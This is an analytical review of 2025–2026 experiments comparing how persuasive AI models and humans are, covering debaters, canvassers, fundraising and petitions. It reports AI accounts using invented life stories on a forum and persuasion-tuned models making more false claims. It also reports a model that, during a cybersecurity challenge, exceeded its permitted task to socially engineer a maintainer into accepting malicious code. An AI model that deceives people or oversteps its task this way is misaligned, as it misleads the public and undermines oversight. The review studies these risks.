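The choice of threads both helped and hurt the AI. The filter removed threads about recent events, where the AI's knowledge would have been out of date. If the human rate of 2.7% covers the whole forum, it includes people's arguments on those topics. On the other hand, people answer the posts that interest them, while the AI had to answer whichever posts the software assigned to it.

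The AI's advantage in effort was much larger. It posted the best of 16 drafts, while the human average includes every hasty reply. The comparison with experts partly addresses this, since those users had shown they could win deltas, but they too had no reason to write 16 versions of a comment. The AI accounts also replied early, when a poster was more likely to be reading and other people hadn't yet made the same points. The researchers report that their results held after they adjusted for reply time.

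The false identities are harder to adjust for. A commenter who claims personal experience of the issue offers evidence that the poster can't check, and an honest commenter can do this only when the claim is true. The draft doesn't separate replies that used an invented life story from those that didn't, so readers can't tell how many deltas were due to the stories.

Linch argues that the lying makes the experiment more realistic, because anyone using AI for a harmful campaign would lie too. That is a good reason to take the result seriously as a warning about fraud or propaganda. But it doesn't do much to show whether AI is the better persuader, because a human propagandist can also invent a life story. The quiz with Claude was fairer in this respect, since the researchers told both the AI and the human persuaders to mislead people on some of the questions.

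## Debate champions, tournament winners and canvassers

In a series of experiments from October 2025 to May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues matched AI against people who had prepared for the contest and would earn more by winning it. Neither OpenAI nor the Zurich team had done this. Study 1 and Study 3 tested how far a persuader could shift someone's opinion on a policy. The human persuaders in Study 1 were elite competitive debaters, ordinary online workers, and people who had made it through a persuasion tournament. In Study 3 they were professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

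### Ten policies and six models

In each conversation, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on UK policy. These included allowing more immigrants, keeping the monarchy, legalizing physician-assisted suicide, banning social media for under-16s, raising the state pension age, and backing a peace deal in which Ukraine gives up territory. Every statement included a drawback, so targets saw a major objection before the persuader began. The immigration statement, for example, called for more immigrants "even if it puts a strain on public services".

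Targets rated the position before and after the chat, without learning whether their partner was a person or a machine. A typical chat had six turns, each made up of one message from the target and one reply. The researchers never asked targets to guess what their partner was, because most took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. Across Studies 1 to 3, 4,055 targets held 16,088 conversations, or about four each. The analysis adjusts for how many conversations a target had already had.

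The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Study 3 used only three models. All had instructions to persuade by providing information, the most effective approach for changing attitudes in earlier experiments. In a sense, these instructions meant the AI was also prepared, and the debaters didn't see them until a later experiment.

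The human persuaders had to type everything during the conversation. The software disabled copying and pasting, so that nobody could pass off AI-written text as their own.

### How the humans qualified

The 132 random workers formed a representative sample of the UK, and their bonus copied the one in the quiz by Schoenegger and colleagues.

The researchers recruited the second group through a tournament held before Study 1. They wanted to know whether persuasion has an equivalent of "superforecasters", the small minority of amateurs who consistently beat their peers at predicting world events. Over three weeks and four rounds, 1,154 Prolific workers held 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of 2,634 targets. The most persuasive workers in each round advanced to the next. The researchers invited roughly the top 10% to Study 1, and 87 took part.

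The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions, and on average they had competed for almost nine years. Hackenburg and colleagues chose debaters because earlier research had found that conversations full of facts and arguments can be especially effective at changing views on policy, and competitive debaters train to produce such arguments quickly. The debaters also voted for the positions they expected to argue most persuasively, and every other group had to argue those same positions.

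The 19 canvassers had the most experience of persuading strangers, but it was in fundraising, and in Study 3 they typed arguments about pensions and the monarchy. Study 4 tested canvassers from the same firm on raising money.

| Human group | Preparation | Pay | Persuasive effect | AI's lead (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random workers | None | £12 an hour, plus £10 for the top 10% | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
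| 87 tournament survivors | 4 days' notice, about 13 tournament conversations | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation, prizes | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | 21 days' notice, about 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations, choice of positions | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation, prizes | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 7 days' notice | £140 an hour, prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

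The prizes were £1,000, £750, £500 and £250 for the four most persuasive people in a group. The payment per conversation was £15 multiplied by the ratio of the person's effect to the AI's. Someone who matched the AI would have earned £15 each time, and someone half as persuasive would have earned £7.50. Since the AI's effect was about 13 points, each extra point was worth a little over £1 per conversation. Over the whole study, these payments came to about £159 for a typical debater, far more than anyone could win in the Schoenegger quiz.

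The humans might have done better if they had been told how persuasive they were. The tournament survivors learned only whether they had advanced, and the debaters used their practice conversations to get used to the software without finding out which arguments had worked. A debater could have spent three weeks refining an argument that didn't persuade people. The debaters later received this feedback in Study 2.

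### AI's lead over each group

AI beat all four groups by margins that chance can't plausibly explain. Its smallest lead was 4.6 points, over the debaters, and the lower bound of the interval for that lead is 3.1. Linch calls the experimental set-ups "quite contrived" but describes the AI's advantage within them as robust.

The order of the human groups is much less certain. The online post *gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating* says the results seem to show that elite debaters are more persuasive than laypeople and canvassers. The debaters were clearly better than the random workers, by 3.6 points. But even with nine years of competitive debating, three weeks' notice and a choice of topics, they led the amateurs who had come through an online tournament by only 1.1 points and the canvassers by 1.4. With about 1,000 conversations per group, gaps of that size could easily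 be due to chance.

The paper also reports a second figure for AI's lead over the debaters, 6.0 points, with an interval from 4.6 to 7.4. This figure compares the debaters with the AI in Study 1 alone, where the AI moved people by more than 14 points. The leads in the table compare each human group with the AI's average across Studies 1, 2 and 3, which was about 12.9 points.

Both figures are valid, but they measure slightly different things. The 6.0 is closer to a pure randomized comparison, because the software assigned people from the same pool, during the same weeks, to either the debaters or the AI. The pooled figure of 4.6 uses more data and compares every group with the same opponent, which makes it easier to rank the humans. It is also the more conservative estimate of AI's lead over champions.

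For the canvassers, by contrast, a comparison within the same study would probably shrink the AI's lead to less than 5.9 points. The AI's average effect was about 13.9 points in Studies 1 and 2 but fell to 12.9 when Study 3 was added, which suggests that the AI did less well in Study 3, the canvassers' study. This is only an inference, since the control groups also differed. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each study separately and found no meaningful differences between them.

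Dropout can also distort an experiment's results. In Study 1, 5.0% of the targets matched with a partner never gave a final rating, and the share was lower among those talking to an AI. Because more people dropped out when talking to humans, the human persuaders would look better than they were if those who left were unusually stubborn, and worse if they were unusually open-minded. The researchers recalculated the lead under the assumption least favorable to AI, and AI still came out ahead. In Study 3, dropout rates were about the same in every group.

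### Where the lead was larger or smaller

In the data from Studies 1 and 2, AI led human persuaders not only on average but on each of the ten policies, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. This is a strong result because the debaters had picked the topics.

The researchers also divided the targets by 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics, which produced 49 overlapping subgroups. AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of them, ranging from 3.3 to 9.0 points. The lack of significance in the other four doesn't mean that humans were as persuasive as AI there, because estimates from small subgroups can easily be imprecise. Everyone in these subgroups had signed up for a paid online study, though, so the breakdown shows only that the lead was consistent within an opt-in audience.

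After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, only two of the 14 characteristics clearly changed the size of the lead.

| Characteristic of the target | AI's lead when it was low (25th percentile) | AI's lead when it was high (75th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the position beforehand | 8.7 | 3.7 |
| Knowledge of the issue beforehand | 7.0 | 5.4 |

The first difference arises partly because people who start near the top of the rating scale have little room to move up, whoever the persuader is, as with the easy quiz questions. The scale can't show whether AI also has a real advantage with opponents.

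The difference by knowledge is smaller, but it fits the idea that AI persuades by telling people things they didn't know, since well-informed people have already heard more of the facts. Still, knowing the subject gave them little protection, as AI kept a lead of more than 5 points among them.

AI also persuaded a larger share of opponents to change sides. Among targets who had opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups. AI's conversion rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of the human groups combined (interval 12.9 to 20.1).

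This measure is easier to picture than a shift of 13 points, but it doesn't show how far people moved. If the dividing line is the middle of the scale, someone who moves from 45 to 55 counts as a convert, while someone who moves from 5 to 45 doesn't. AI's 48% conversion rate may therefore include many people who were only mildly opposed to the policy at the start. Some might also have crossed the line without being persuaded, which would raise the rates for both AI and humans.

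### Could any one person match the AI?

Tadepalli says the study shows that the best AIs out-persuade "the best humans we can find". Group averages can't settle a claim about exceptional people, because a group of debaters could lose to the AI by 4.6 points on average and still include one who beats it.

Hackenburg and colleagues looked for a person more persuasive than the AI by estimating the effect of every human persuader in Studies 1 and 2. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, because 43 debaters took part in both studies. None of the estimates was above the AI's. The highest, for a debater coached for Study 2, was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's. The researchers also calculated from the spread of the estimates that a new person drawn from any of the groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating the AI.

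These results are less conclusive than they sound because each person held few conversations. The debaters held about 18 each in Study 1, the tournament survivors about 11 and the random workers about 8. People's ratings change for many reasons unrelated to the persuader, so luck has a large effect on an average over 18 conversations.

To see how large, suppose that targets' changes of view have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is roughly consistent with the width of the published intervals. The uncertainty in one debater's average (its standard error) is then

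20 ÷ √18 ≈ 4.7 points

A debater whose true effect was 8 points could easily have a measured effect anywhere from −1 to 17 points. Estimates this imprecise can't reliably distinguish a mediocre debater from one who matches or beats the AI.

Because of this noise, the researchers didn't use each person's raw average. They used a method that pulls every estimate toward the average for that person's group, which statisticians call shrinkage:

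estimate = group average + *w* × (own average − group average)

The weight *w* is between 0 and 1. It depends on *τ*, the standard deviation of true ability within the group, *σ*, the standard deviation of individual results, and *n*, the number of conversations:

*w* = *τ*² ÷ (*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*)

Suppose that *τ* is 2 points, about what the published probability for the tournament survivors implies. With *σ* at 20 and *n* at 18, *w* is 4 ÷ 26.2, or about 0.15. A debater who averaged 20 points in a group that averaged 8 would get an estimate of 9.8. For that estimate to reach 14 and match the AI, the debater would have to average about 47 points over 18 conversations.

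Shrinkage is a sensible way to estimate someone's true ability from a short record, because extreme results usually owe a lot to luck. But it also makes it very unlikely that any of the 318 estimates would exceed the AI's, even if one of those people was just as persuasive. It pulled the estimates so strongly toward the average that the highest was 9.9 points, compared with an average of 9.7 for coached debaters. The best coached debater may have been far better than the average one, but 25 conversations each were too few to tell.

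The tournament had the same problem. Those who got through had held only about 13 conversations each, so luck must have decided many of the places. The 87 people in Study 1 were probably more persuasive than average, but are unlikely to have been the top 87 of the 1,154 entrants.

The shrunken estimates are still evidence of how common great persuaders are. If some debaters had been twice as good as others, the raw averages would have spread more widely than luck alone could explain, and the method would have shrunk the estimates less. There was little extra spread, which suggests that most people within a group were of similar ability. The chance of less than 0.1% comes from extending this pattern to untested people, assuming that ability follows a bell curve. That assumption is hardest to check at the far end of the curve, where a great persuader would be.

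### The check without shrinkage

When Hackenburg and colleagues repeated the analysis without shrinkage, 3 of the 318 estimates were above the AI's by a statistically significant margin when tested individually. They note that about 16 such results would be expected by chance, and conclude that the three are not evidence of anyone beating the AI.

The comparison with 16 is less reassuring than it looks, because 16 (5% of 318) is the number of false alarms to expect if every persuader were exactly as good as the AI. Most were well below that level, so false alarms should have been much rarer. On the assumptions above, with everyone performing at their group's average, there would have been about one. Three is slightly more than that, which could be luck or could mean that a few of these people were unusually good.

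The check was also likely to miss anyone who did match the AI. By design, a person exactly as persuasive as the AI would pass only one time in 20. Even a debater who was truly 5 points better than the AI would pass less than a third of the time after 18 conversations. A researcher would need about 100 of a debater's conversations to be reasonably sure of detecting that the debater fell 5 points short of the AI.

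The canvassers had the most conversations per person, about 51 each, and adding them didn't change the researchers' conclusions, though there were only 19 of them.

In March 2026, three months before the paper came out, Hackenburg previewed the experiments for psychologists at Cambridge in a talk titled *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?* The study gives a good answer to a related question, whether AI is more persuasive than elite debaters as a group when both argue by text. The four world champions would have held about 74 conversations in total in Study 1, which is enough to estimate a rough average for the four but too few to judge any one of them.

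### The title gains three words

The paper first appeared in June 2026 under the title *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. Clark (2026) covered it in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 462* under the heading "AI can decisively out-persuade humans" and called the results "definitive". Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, whose Claude models were among those in the experiments. Neither his heading nor Techdirt's July headline mentions text, but the paper's title didn't mention it at that point either.

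The revised version of November 9 added "in text-based dialogue" and also narrowed the conclusion. In an earlier version, the conclusion was that AI was more persuasive than "the most prepared, incentivized, and expert humans we could recruit". The revision limits the comparison to text-based conversation and to "the expert humans we tested". In Studies 1 and 3, these were 75 debaters and canvassers, all strangers to the people they tried to persuade.

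## Coaching the humans and slowing down the AI

The debaters in Study 1 got no feedback on their arguments, and they had to type their replies while the AI produced text almost instantly. To address both disadvantages in Study 2, Hackenburg and colleagues coached 43 of the 56 debaters with the help of the AI that had beaten them. They also tested an AI that had to write about as briefly and slowly as a person.

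### Eight hours with the AI

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether debaters could become more persuasive by studying the AI, as board game players have improved by studying AI systems that outplay them. In two four-hour sessions, the debaters used a tool that showed their Study 1 conversations and how far each target's opinion had moved. They could see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in a conversation, read its instructions and practice against it. They then argued for the same policies again, with the same prizes on offer and bonuses that came to about £267 each.

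After the coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were about 10 words (19%) longer and made 54% more checkable claims, up from roughly 3 per conversation to 4.6. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the coaching may have helped a little or not at all.

The AI's lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 points to 4.1 (interval 2.5 to 5.7). About half of this drop came from the debaters' improvement, and the rest from the AI doing slightly less well in Study 2 than in Study 1. The debaters' extra point might not be due to the coaching, because no uncoached debaters took part in Study 2, and more practice could have produced the same gain.

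The coached debaters had the largest effect of any human group, at 9.7 points over the control group. A longer course might have increased that effect, but it couldn't have taught them to write as fast as the AI.

### An AI at human speed

A persuader's throughput, the amount of text they deliver in a given time, depends on how long their messages are and how fast they reply. In Study 1, debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. Over six replies, someone matched with a debater would have waited about nine and a half minutes for about 320 words, while someone matched with the AI would have received nearly 1,800 words with less than six seconds of waiting.

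For the constrained AI, the researchers set targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per message, based on the debaters in Study 1. Speed was easy to control, because the software could hold back each reply for a randomly chosen time. Length was harder, because AI models follow instructions about length only loosely. Some kept writing too much and others too little. The researchers therefore changed the length they asked for every day, using this formula:

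*ℓ*ₜ = (*E* − *p*ₜ*M*ₜ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₜ)

*E* is the debaters' average message length, *M*ₜ is the AI model's average so far, and *p*ₜ is the share of planned conversations already held. The result, *ℓ*ₜ, is the length to ask for next, which is the length the remaining messages need for the overall average to equal *E*.

Suppose that the debaters averaged 51 words, and that halfway through the study a model has averaged 60. The researchers should then ask it for

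(51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 42 words

Half the messages at 60 words and half at 42 give an average of 51, the target. If the model were still averaging 60 words after 80% of the conversations, the formula would give a length of 15 words for the rest. In practice the constrained AI averaged about 55 words, slightly above the target but below the coached debaters' average, which had risen to about 61.

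Under the constraint, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The constrained AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the normal one (interval 2.8 to 5.5). The software assigned targets to the two versions at random, so this is good evidence that the constraint made the AI less persuasive.

Even so, the slowed-down AI did as well as elite debaters who had trained against it. Its effect of about 9.7 points was well above the 4.7 for random online workers and the 6.9 for professional canvassers, though those groups were in other studies. Writing speed can therefore explain why AI beat coached debaters, but it probably isn't the whole reason it beat everyone else. Whether an AI should have to write at human speed depends on what the comparison is for.

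### Counting the claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI used its extra text to fit in more facts. To test this, they had software pick out every fact-checkable claim a persuader made and check it by searching the web. Claim density, the number of such claims in a conversation, averaged about 37 for the normal AI and about 12 for the constrained AI.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' average persuasive effects (*R*² = 0.89). The researchers used the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling goes with about the same gain in persuasion.

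A rough calculation shows the size of that gain. The uncoached debaters made about 3 claims per conversation and had an effect of 8.3 points, while the AI made 37 claims and had an effect of about 13.9 points. Going from 3 to 37 takes 3.6 doublings, so each doubling is worth about 1.5 points. The coached debaters made 54% more claims, which is about 0.6 of a doubling and should have added about 1 point. The researchers measured a gain of about that size, so the coaching may have worked as well as could be expected given how few claims it added.

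The targets' ratings of their partners also fit this explanation. When the AI was constrained, their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned from it each fell by about 12 points on average. Their enjoyment and sense of being understood fell by only 6 or 7 points, and they found the constrained AI more human-like. But the drop in enjoyment could have reduced persuasion by itself.

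### Earlier evidence from 19 models

The idea that facts make AI persuasive came from a much larger set of experiments, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). The experiments tested 19 models on 707 political positions with 76,977 participants in the UK, but included no human persuaders.

In each conversation, the model received one of eight instructions. One was to give as many facts and as much evidence as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the target's moral values, or use "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out and listens to the target's views. A basic instruction was just to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to give facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing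 did worse than the basic instruction.

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. In the most successful method, they used 56,283 conversations to train a second AI to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the open-source models' baseline effect of 7.3 points. Giving models personal information about the target added only 0.4 points on average, in a sample large enough to measure such a small effect. The personal profiles in Salvi and colleagues' debates are therefore less likely to have made GPT-4 much more persuasive.

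As in the later expert study, the most persuasive versions usually made the most claims. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues pointed out that AI might therefore overtake even elite human persuaders, since no person can produce so much information during a conversation.

Newer models may make even more claims per message. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports about 2.0, versus an average of 0.7 in the *Science* experiments. The newer model is the most obvious reason for the difference, but nobody has tested it side by side with the older ones, and the 0.7 figure averages over many models and instructions.

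### More claims, and more false ones

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

| Change to the model | Change in persuasive effect | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Telling it to use information | +2.3 points on average | One version of GPT-4o fell from 78% accurate claims to 62% |
| Choosing the reply with the best predicted effect (open-source models) | +2.3 points | 2.2 percentage points fewer accurate claims |
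| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 points | 12.5 percentage points fewer accurate claims |
| Training it to imitate successful conversations (open-source models) | +0.3 points, which could be chance | 4.9 percentage points more accurate claims |

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues selected the conversations expected to be most persuasive, given the model, training and instructions. The average effect in these conversations was 15.9 points. The AI made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% inaccurate across all conditions.

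The errors may be a side effect of making so many claims. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the experiments with several universities, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model producing a great many claims may run out of facts it can state accurately and fill the gap with weaker material. The pattern therefore doesn't show that lying persuades people better than telling the truth.

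The researchers tested this by telling one model to make up information. Its effect was 0.7 points lower than with the ordinary instruction to use information, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence, because the instruction to lie raised the share of inaccurate claims by just 2.5 percentage points, too little to have changed the model's persuasiveness much. A more useful finding is that conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

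When Hackenburg and colleagues counted only accurate claims in the expert study, the prediction got worse, with *R*² falling from 0.89 to 0.75. They also found that targets were bad at noticing false claims. A persuader who doesn't mind being wrong can therefore make more claims without losing much credibility, at least with people who can't or don't check the claims.

### What claim density leaves unexplained

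Study 2 made the AI's messages both shorter and slower, so it can't show which change caused the AI to lose its lead. Separating the two effects would require also testing an AI that writes long messages slowly and one that writes short messages quickly. The slow AI with long messages would keep its lead if message length is what matters, and lose it if the delay is.

The number of claims also predicts the wrong result for the central comparison. The constrained AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the coached debaters about 4.6, a difference of 1.4 doublings. At 1.5 points per doubling, the AI should have led by about 2 points, but the two tied. The debaters seem to have persuaded people more with each claim, or else the slow replies hurt the AI for reasons unrelated to facts. The paper's own analysis also favored humans at equal claim density, by an estimated 1.4 points, with an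 interval from −0.1 to 3.0. When the researchers left out the constrained AI, the estimate changed to 0.9 points in the AI's favor, which could easily be chance.

The *R*² of 0.89 is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from only 13 groups. Humans made few claims and had small effects, while most of the AI models made many claims and had large effects, so any other difference between humans and AI, such as spelling or politeness, might have predicted the results nearly as well. The researchers respond that the pattern also holds among the human groups alone, again with an *R*² of 0.89. But there were only four human groups, and a fit that close would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

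Extra claims also don't fully explain the gain from training models to persuade. When the open-source models used the replies with the best predicted effect, they made only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would produce a gain of about 0.35 points, but the researchers measured 2.3, so the chosen replies must have been better in some other way too. Across all conditions in the *Science* experiments, claim density explained an estimated 44% of the variation in effects between conditions, and 75% among models trained by companies such as OpenAI.

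Two other teams have tested the role of facts more directly and got different results. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had GPT-4 argue with Americans about a conspiracy theory each participant believed.

| Version of the AI | Words | Claims | Fall in belief (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,226 | 26.2 | 10.9 |
| Told to be brief | 588 | 17.7 | 13.8 |
| Told to use no facts or reasoning | n/a | n/a | 3.8 |

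Removing facts and reasoning clearly weakened the AI, while halving its text did not. The second result is compatible with the claim-density explanation. By the rough calculation above, losing a third of the claims should reduce the AI's effect by less than a point, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points. The experiment therefore supports the idea that facts matter but doesn't show how many a persuader needs. Costello and colleagues suggest that people might do about as well as AI if they could supply comparable evidence.

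*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) is harder to reconcile with the explanation. Its two experiments, with 19,145 Americans, used exactly the same instruction to provide information as the *Science* study, and on average it didn't help. GPT-5 raised the share of people supporting its side by about 20 percentage points when simply told to persuade, but by only 11 when given the information instruction. The older GPT-4.1 also did worse with the information instruction. Claude and Grok did slightly better with it, but the differences could be due to chance.

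Chen and colleagues also had an AI rate how much each conversation relied on named sources, evidence and numbers. Conversations rated higher were no more persuasive. This is weaker evidence than GPT-5's drop in persuasiveness, because the AI gave a rating from 1 to 5 rather than counting claims, and models may offer more evidence to people who resist. The experiments also covered only two issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. Still, the instruction can't be relied on across models, since it made one more persuasive and GPT-5 less so. Nobody has explained GPT-5's drop.

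Hackenburg and colleagues leave open why claim density would drive persuasion, if it does. People may be learning things they didn't know. They may also take a stream of facts as a sign of expertise, without absorbing many of them. Or, as the researchers suggest, the AI's long, rapid messages may give people too little time to think of objections. A human persuader with good notes could provide new information more easily than they could match the length and speed of the AI's messages. The claim-density explanation also applies only to opinions so far, because conversations full of information have been less effective at getting people to act.

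### The earlier explanation: confidence

Before the expert study, the main rival explanation was that AI sounds more certain than people do. That explanation comes from the quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, which found that Claude used more words expressing total certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", than the human persuaders did. Quiz takers were also more likely to follow a persuader who used such words often.

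The researchers then estimated how much of Claude's lead came from each of five features of its writing: these extreme words, milder intensifiers, hedges such as "maybe", emotional tone, and total word count. Only the extreme words made a statistically significant contribution, of about 1.4 percentage points. The estimate for total word count was much larger, at 4.8 points, but too imprecise to be significant, with an interval from −1.4 to 10.9. The quiz results therefore don't rule out the possibility that Claude won mainly by writing more. DeepSeek also fits the confidence explanation badly, since it used the extreme words more often than Claude but was less persuasive.

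Hackenburg and colleagues looked for similar markers of conviction in their own conversations, but these didn't explain the AI's lead. Confidence may still have helped in the quiz, where exchanges were short and people often had little to judge by except how sure their partner sounded. By contrast, a 14-minute conversation about the state pension age is long enough to include dozens of facts.

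## Asking for donations, signatures and purchases

The debaters and AI systems competed to change people's answers on a survey. Unlike changing an answer, donating costs money. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) contrasts costly behavior such as donating with the "cheap talk" of stating an opinion.

Many of the harms people fear from AI persuasion also depend on getting someone to act. AISI describes an example in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). During a cybersecurity challenge, a model went beyond its permitted task and used social engineering to try to manipulate the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code.

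### Claude against a fundraising firm

In Study 4, Hackenburg and colleagues gave professional canvassers a task close to their normal job, asking for donations to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from the British firm AppcoUK held 1,020 text conversations, about 57 each. The firm's team had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier studies, held the other fundraising conversations. Each target then decided how much of a £1 study bonus to donate.

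The researchers told Claude to explain what an individual donation achieves, a strategy they call "impact efficacy", rather than to supply facts about an issue, as in the opinion studies.

Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised the share of the bonus that people donated by 21.3 percentage points, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6. Each point is worth a penny, so Claude brought in about 15p more per person than the canvassers did.

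The ratio behind the "more than three times" headline is

1 + (AI's lead ÷ canvassers' effect) = 1 + (14.7 ÷ 6.6) ≈ 3.2

The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect is imprecise. If Claude's lead stays at 14.7, Claude might have been anywhere from 2.3 times as effective as the canvassers, at the upper end of their interval (11.6), to 10.8 times as effective, at the lower end (1.5).

The lead itself is more certain. Its size changed between versions of the paper, but Claude was clearly ahead in both. In an earlier version, Claude's effect was 17.2 points and the canvassers' was 6.4, a lead of 10.8 points (interval 6.4 to 15.1) and a ratio of about 2.7.

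### More givers and larger gifts

Claude raised more than the canvassers because more people gave and the average gift was larger. It increased the share of people who gave anything by 6.0 percentage points (interval 2.6 to 9.5), and the average gift among those who gave was 12.9p higher (interval 10.0 to 15.8).

Larger gifts account for at least 8.7p of the 14.7p lead per person. Nobody could give more than £1, so six extra givers in every hundred people could add at most £6, or 6p per person.

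To see how the two parts combine, suppose 80% of the canvassers' targets gave and the average gift was 60p, which comes to 48p per target. With Claude, 86% would give an average of 72.9p, or about 62.7p per target, which is 14.7p more.

Comparing gift sizes is less reliable than comparing how many people gave. Random assignment made the people asked by Claude and by canvassers alike, but it didn't do the same for those who gave, because Claude seems to have persuaded some people who would have refused a canvasser. The 6-point lead in the share of people who gave is also more useful to a charity that mainly wants new supporters.

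Targets rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven fundraising techniques the researchers asked about, although it had instructions to use only one. The largest gap, 15 points, was for helping people make a specific plan to act. Claude may really have used a wider range of techniques, but people who enjoyed the conversation might also have rated everything about their partner more highly.

### Pennies from a study bonus

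Targets could give away at most £1, which they had just received as a bonus, and giving away part of a bonus is easier than giving away savings. AppcoUK's real donors had given Save the Children about £36 each on average, and many charities want a monthly payment that continues for years. Someone who gives up 60p after a pleasant chat might still refuse to give their bank details.

The £1 limit could also hide some of the canvassers' skill, because a canvasser who is unusually good at finding the one generous person in fifty can't raise more than £1 from that person.

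Hackenburg and colleagues largely accept the objection. They call the donation "consequential but low-stakes" and note that AI's persuasiveness may differ for "large or recurring donations". Their result is good evidence that Claude can persuade people to donate more of a small windfall than these canvassers can by text. It is weaker evidence that a charity would raise more money by replacing its fundraisers with AI, especially as the effect on donations was no longer detectable some months later. Choi and colleagues found that AI callers collected less than human callers from people who owed real debts, though the technology was much older.

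A charity would also have to decide whether to tell people they were chatting with an AI, which the targets in Study 4 didn't know. According to YouGov's *Bots for good?*, 59% of UK adults oppose donation appeals personalized by AI. That opposition might not reduce donations much, since earlier research hasn't found that labeling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

Caffier and colleagues also compared AI with human fundraisers, but used single posts instead of conversations. Americans read six Twitter-style posts, each for a different cancer charity, and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts each person saw. In the first experiment, with 658 participants, students trained in behavioral science wrote the other half. In the second, with 642 participants, members of the public wrote them and had a financial incentive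 to raise as much as possible.

The AI's posts raised slightly more money in both experiments. Every post was limited to 280 characters, so the AI couldn't win by writing more, as it may have against the debaters. But the six posts competed for the same 10 cents, so some of the money that went to AI-written appeals might otherwise have gone to human-written ones. The experiments therefore don't show whether AI increased giving overall.

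### Signing a real petition

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions, in two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK. Each participant chatted for about seven minutes with an AI that either tried to get them to sign a petition or discussed a neutral topic. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear weapons, voting reform, the treatment of pigs and facial recognition. To sign, people had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the campaign.

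The AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in September 2025 and by 19.7 points in March 2026. In the March experiment, the share rose from about 21% to about 40%, according to *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026). The larger effect in March isn't clear evidence that newer models are better at getting signatures, because the AI's instructions and some of the petitions also changed.

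Faisal writes that AI now does better than professional persuaders at changing opinions, getting petitions signed and raising money. The petition experiments can't support the claim about signatures, because they included no human persuaders. The researchers reviewed other petition experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassing, and found that their own effects were similar or larger. But those experiments used different petitions and audiences, so the comparison is rough.

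In the first experiment, participants could also give part of a bonus to the organization behind the petition, and the AI increased these donations by 4.9% of the bonus. This is much less than the 21.3% in Study 4, probably because the AI here was asking for a signature and not for money.

The bonus varied at random from 50p to £4, allowing a small test of whether higher stakes weaken the effect. The AI raised donations by 8p across all bonuses, and by 12p among people with £2 or £4 to give, or about 4% of their average bonus. The effect therefore didn't disappear as the stakes rose within this range, but £4 is still a much smaller stake than a monthly donation.

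Participants could also raise money for the organization by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, at 3p per click. The AI persuaded them to make only 2.3 more clicks on average, and the effect was no longer statistically significant without the child poverty petition. Getting someone to sign a petition may be much easier than getting them to do something tedious.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

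If conversations that change opinions also lead people to act, researchers can study opinions and assume that actions will follow. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested this by comparing versions of the AI. Their first experiment had 15 versions, which combined five models with three kinds of instructions. The second had eight, each with a different persuasion strategy.

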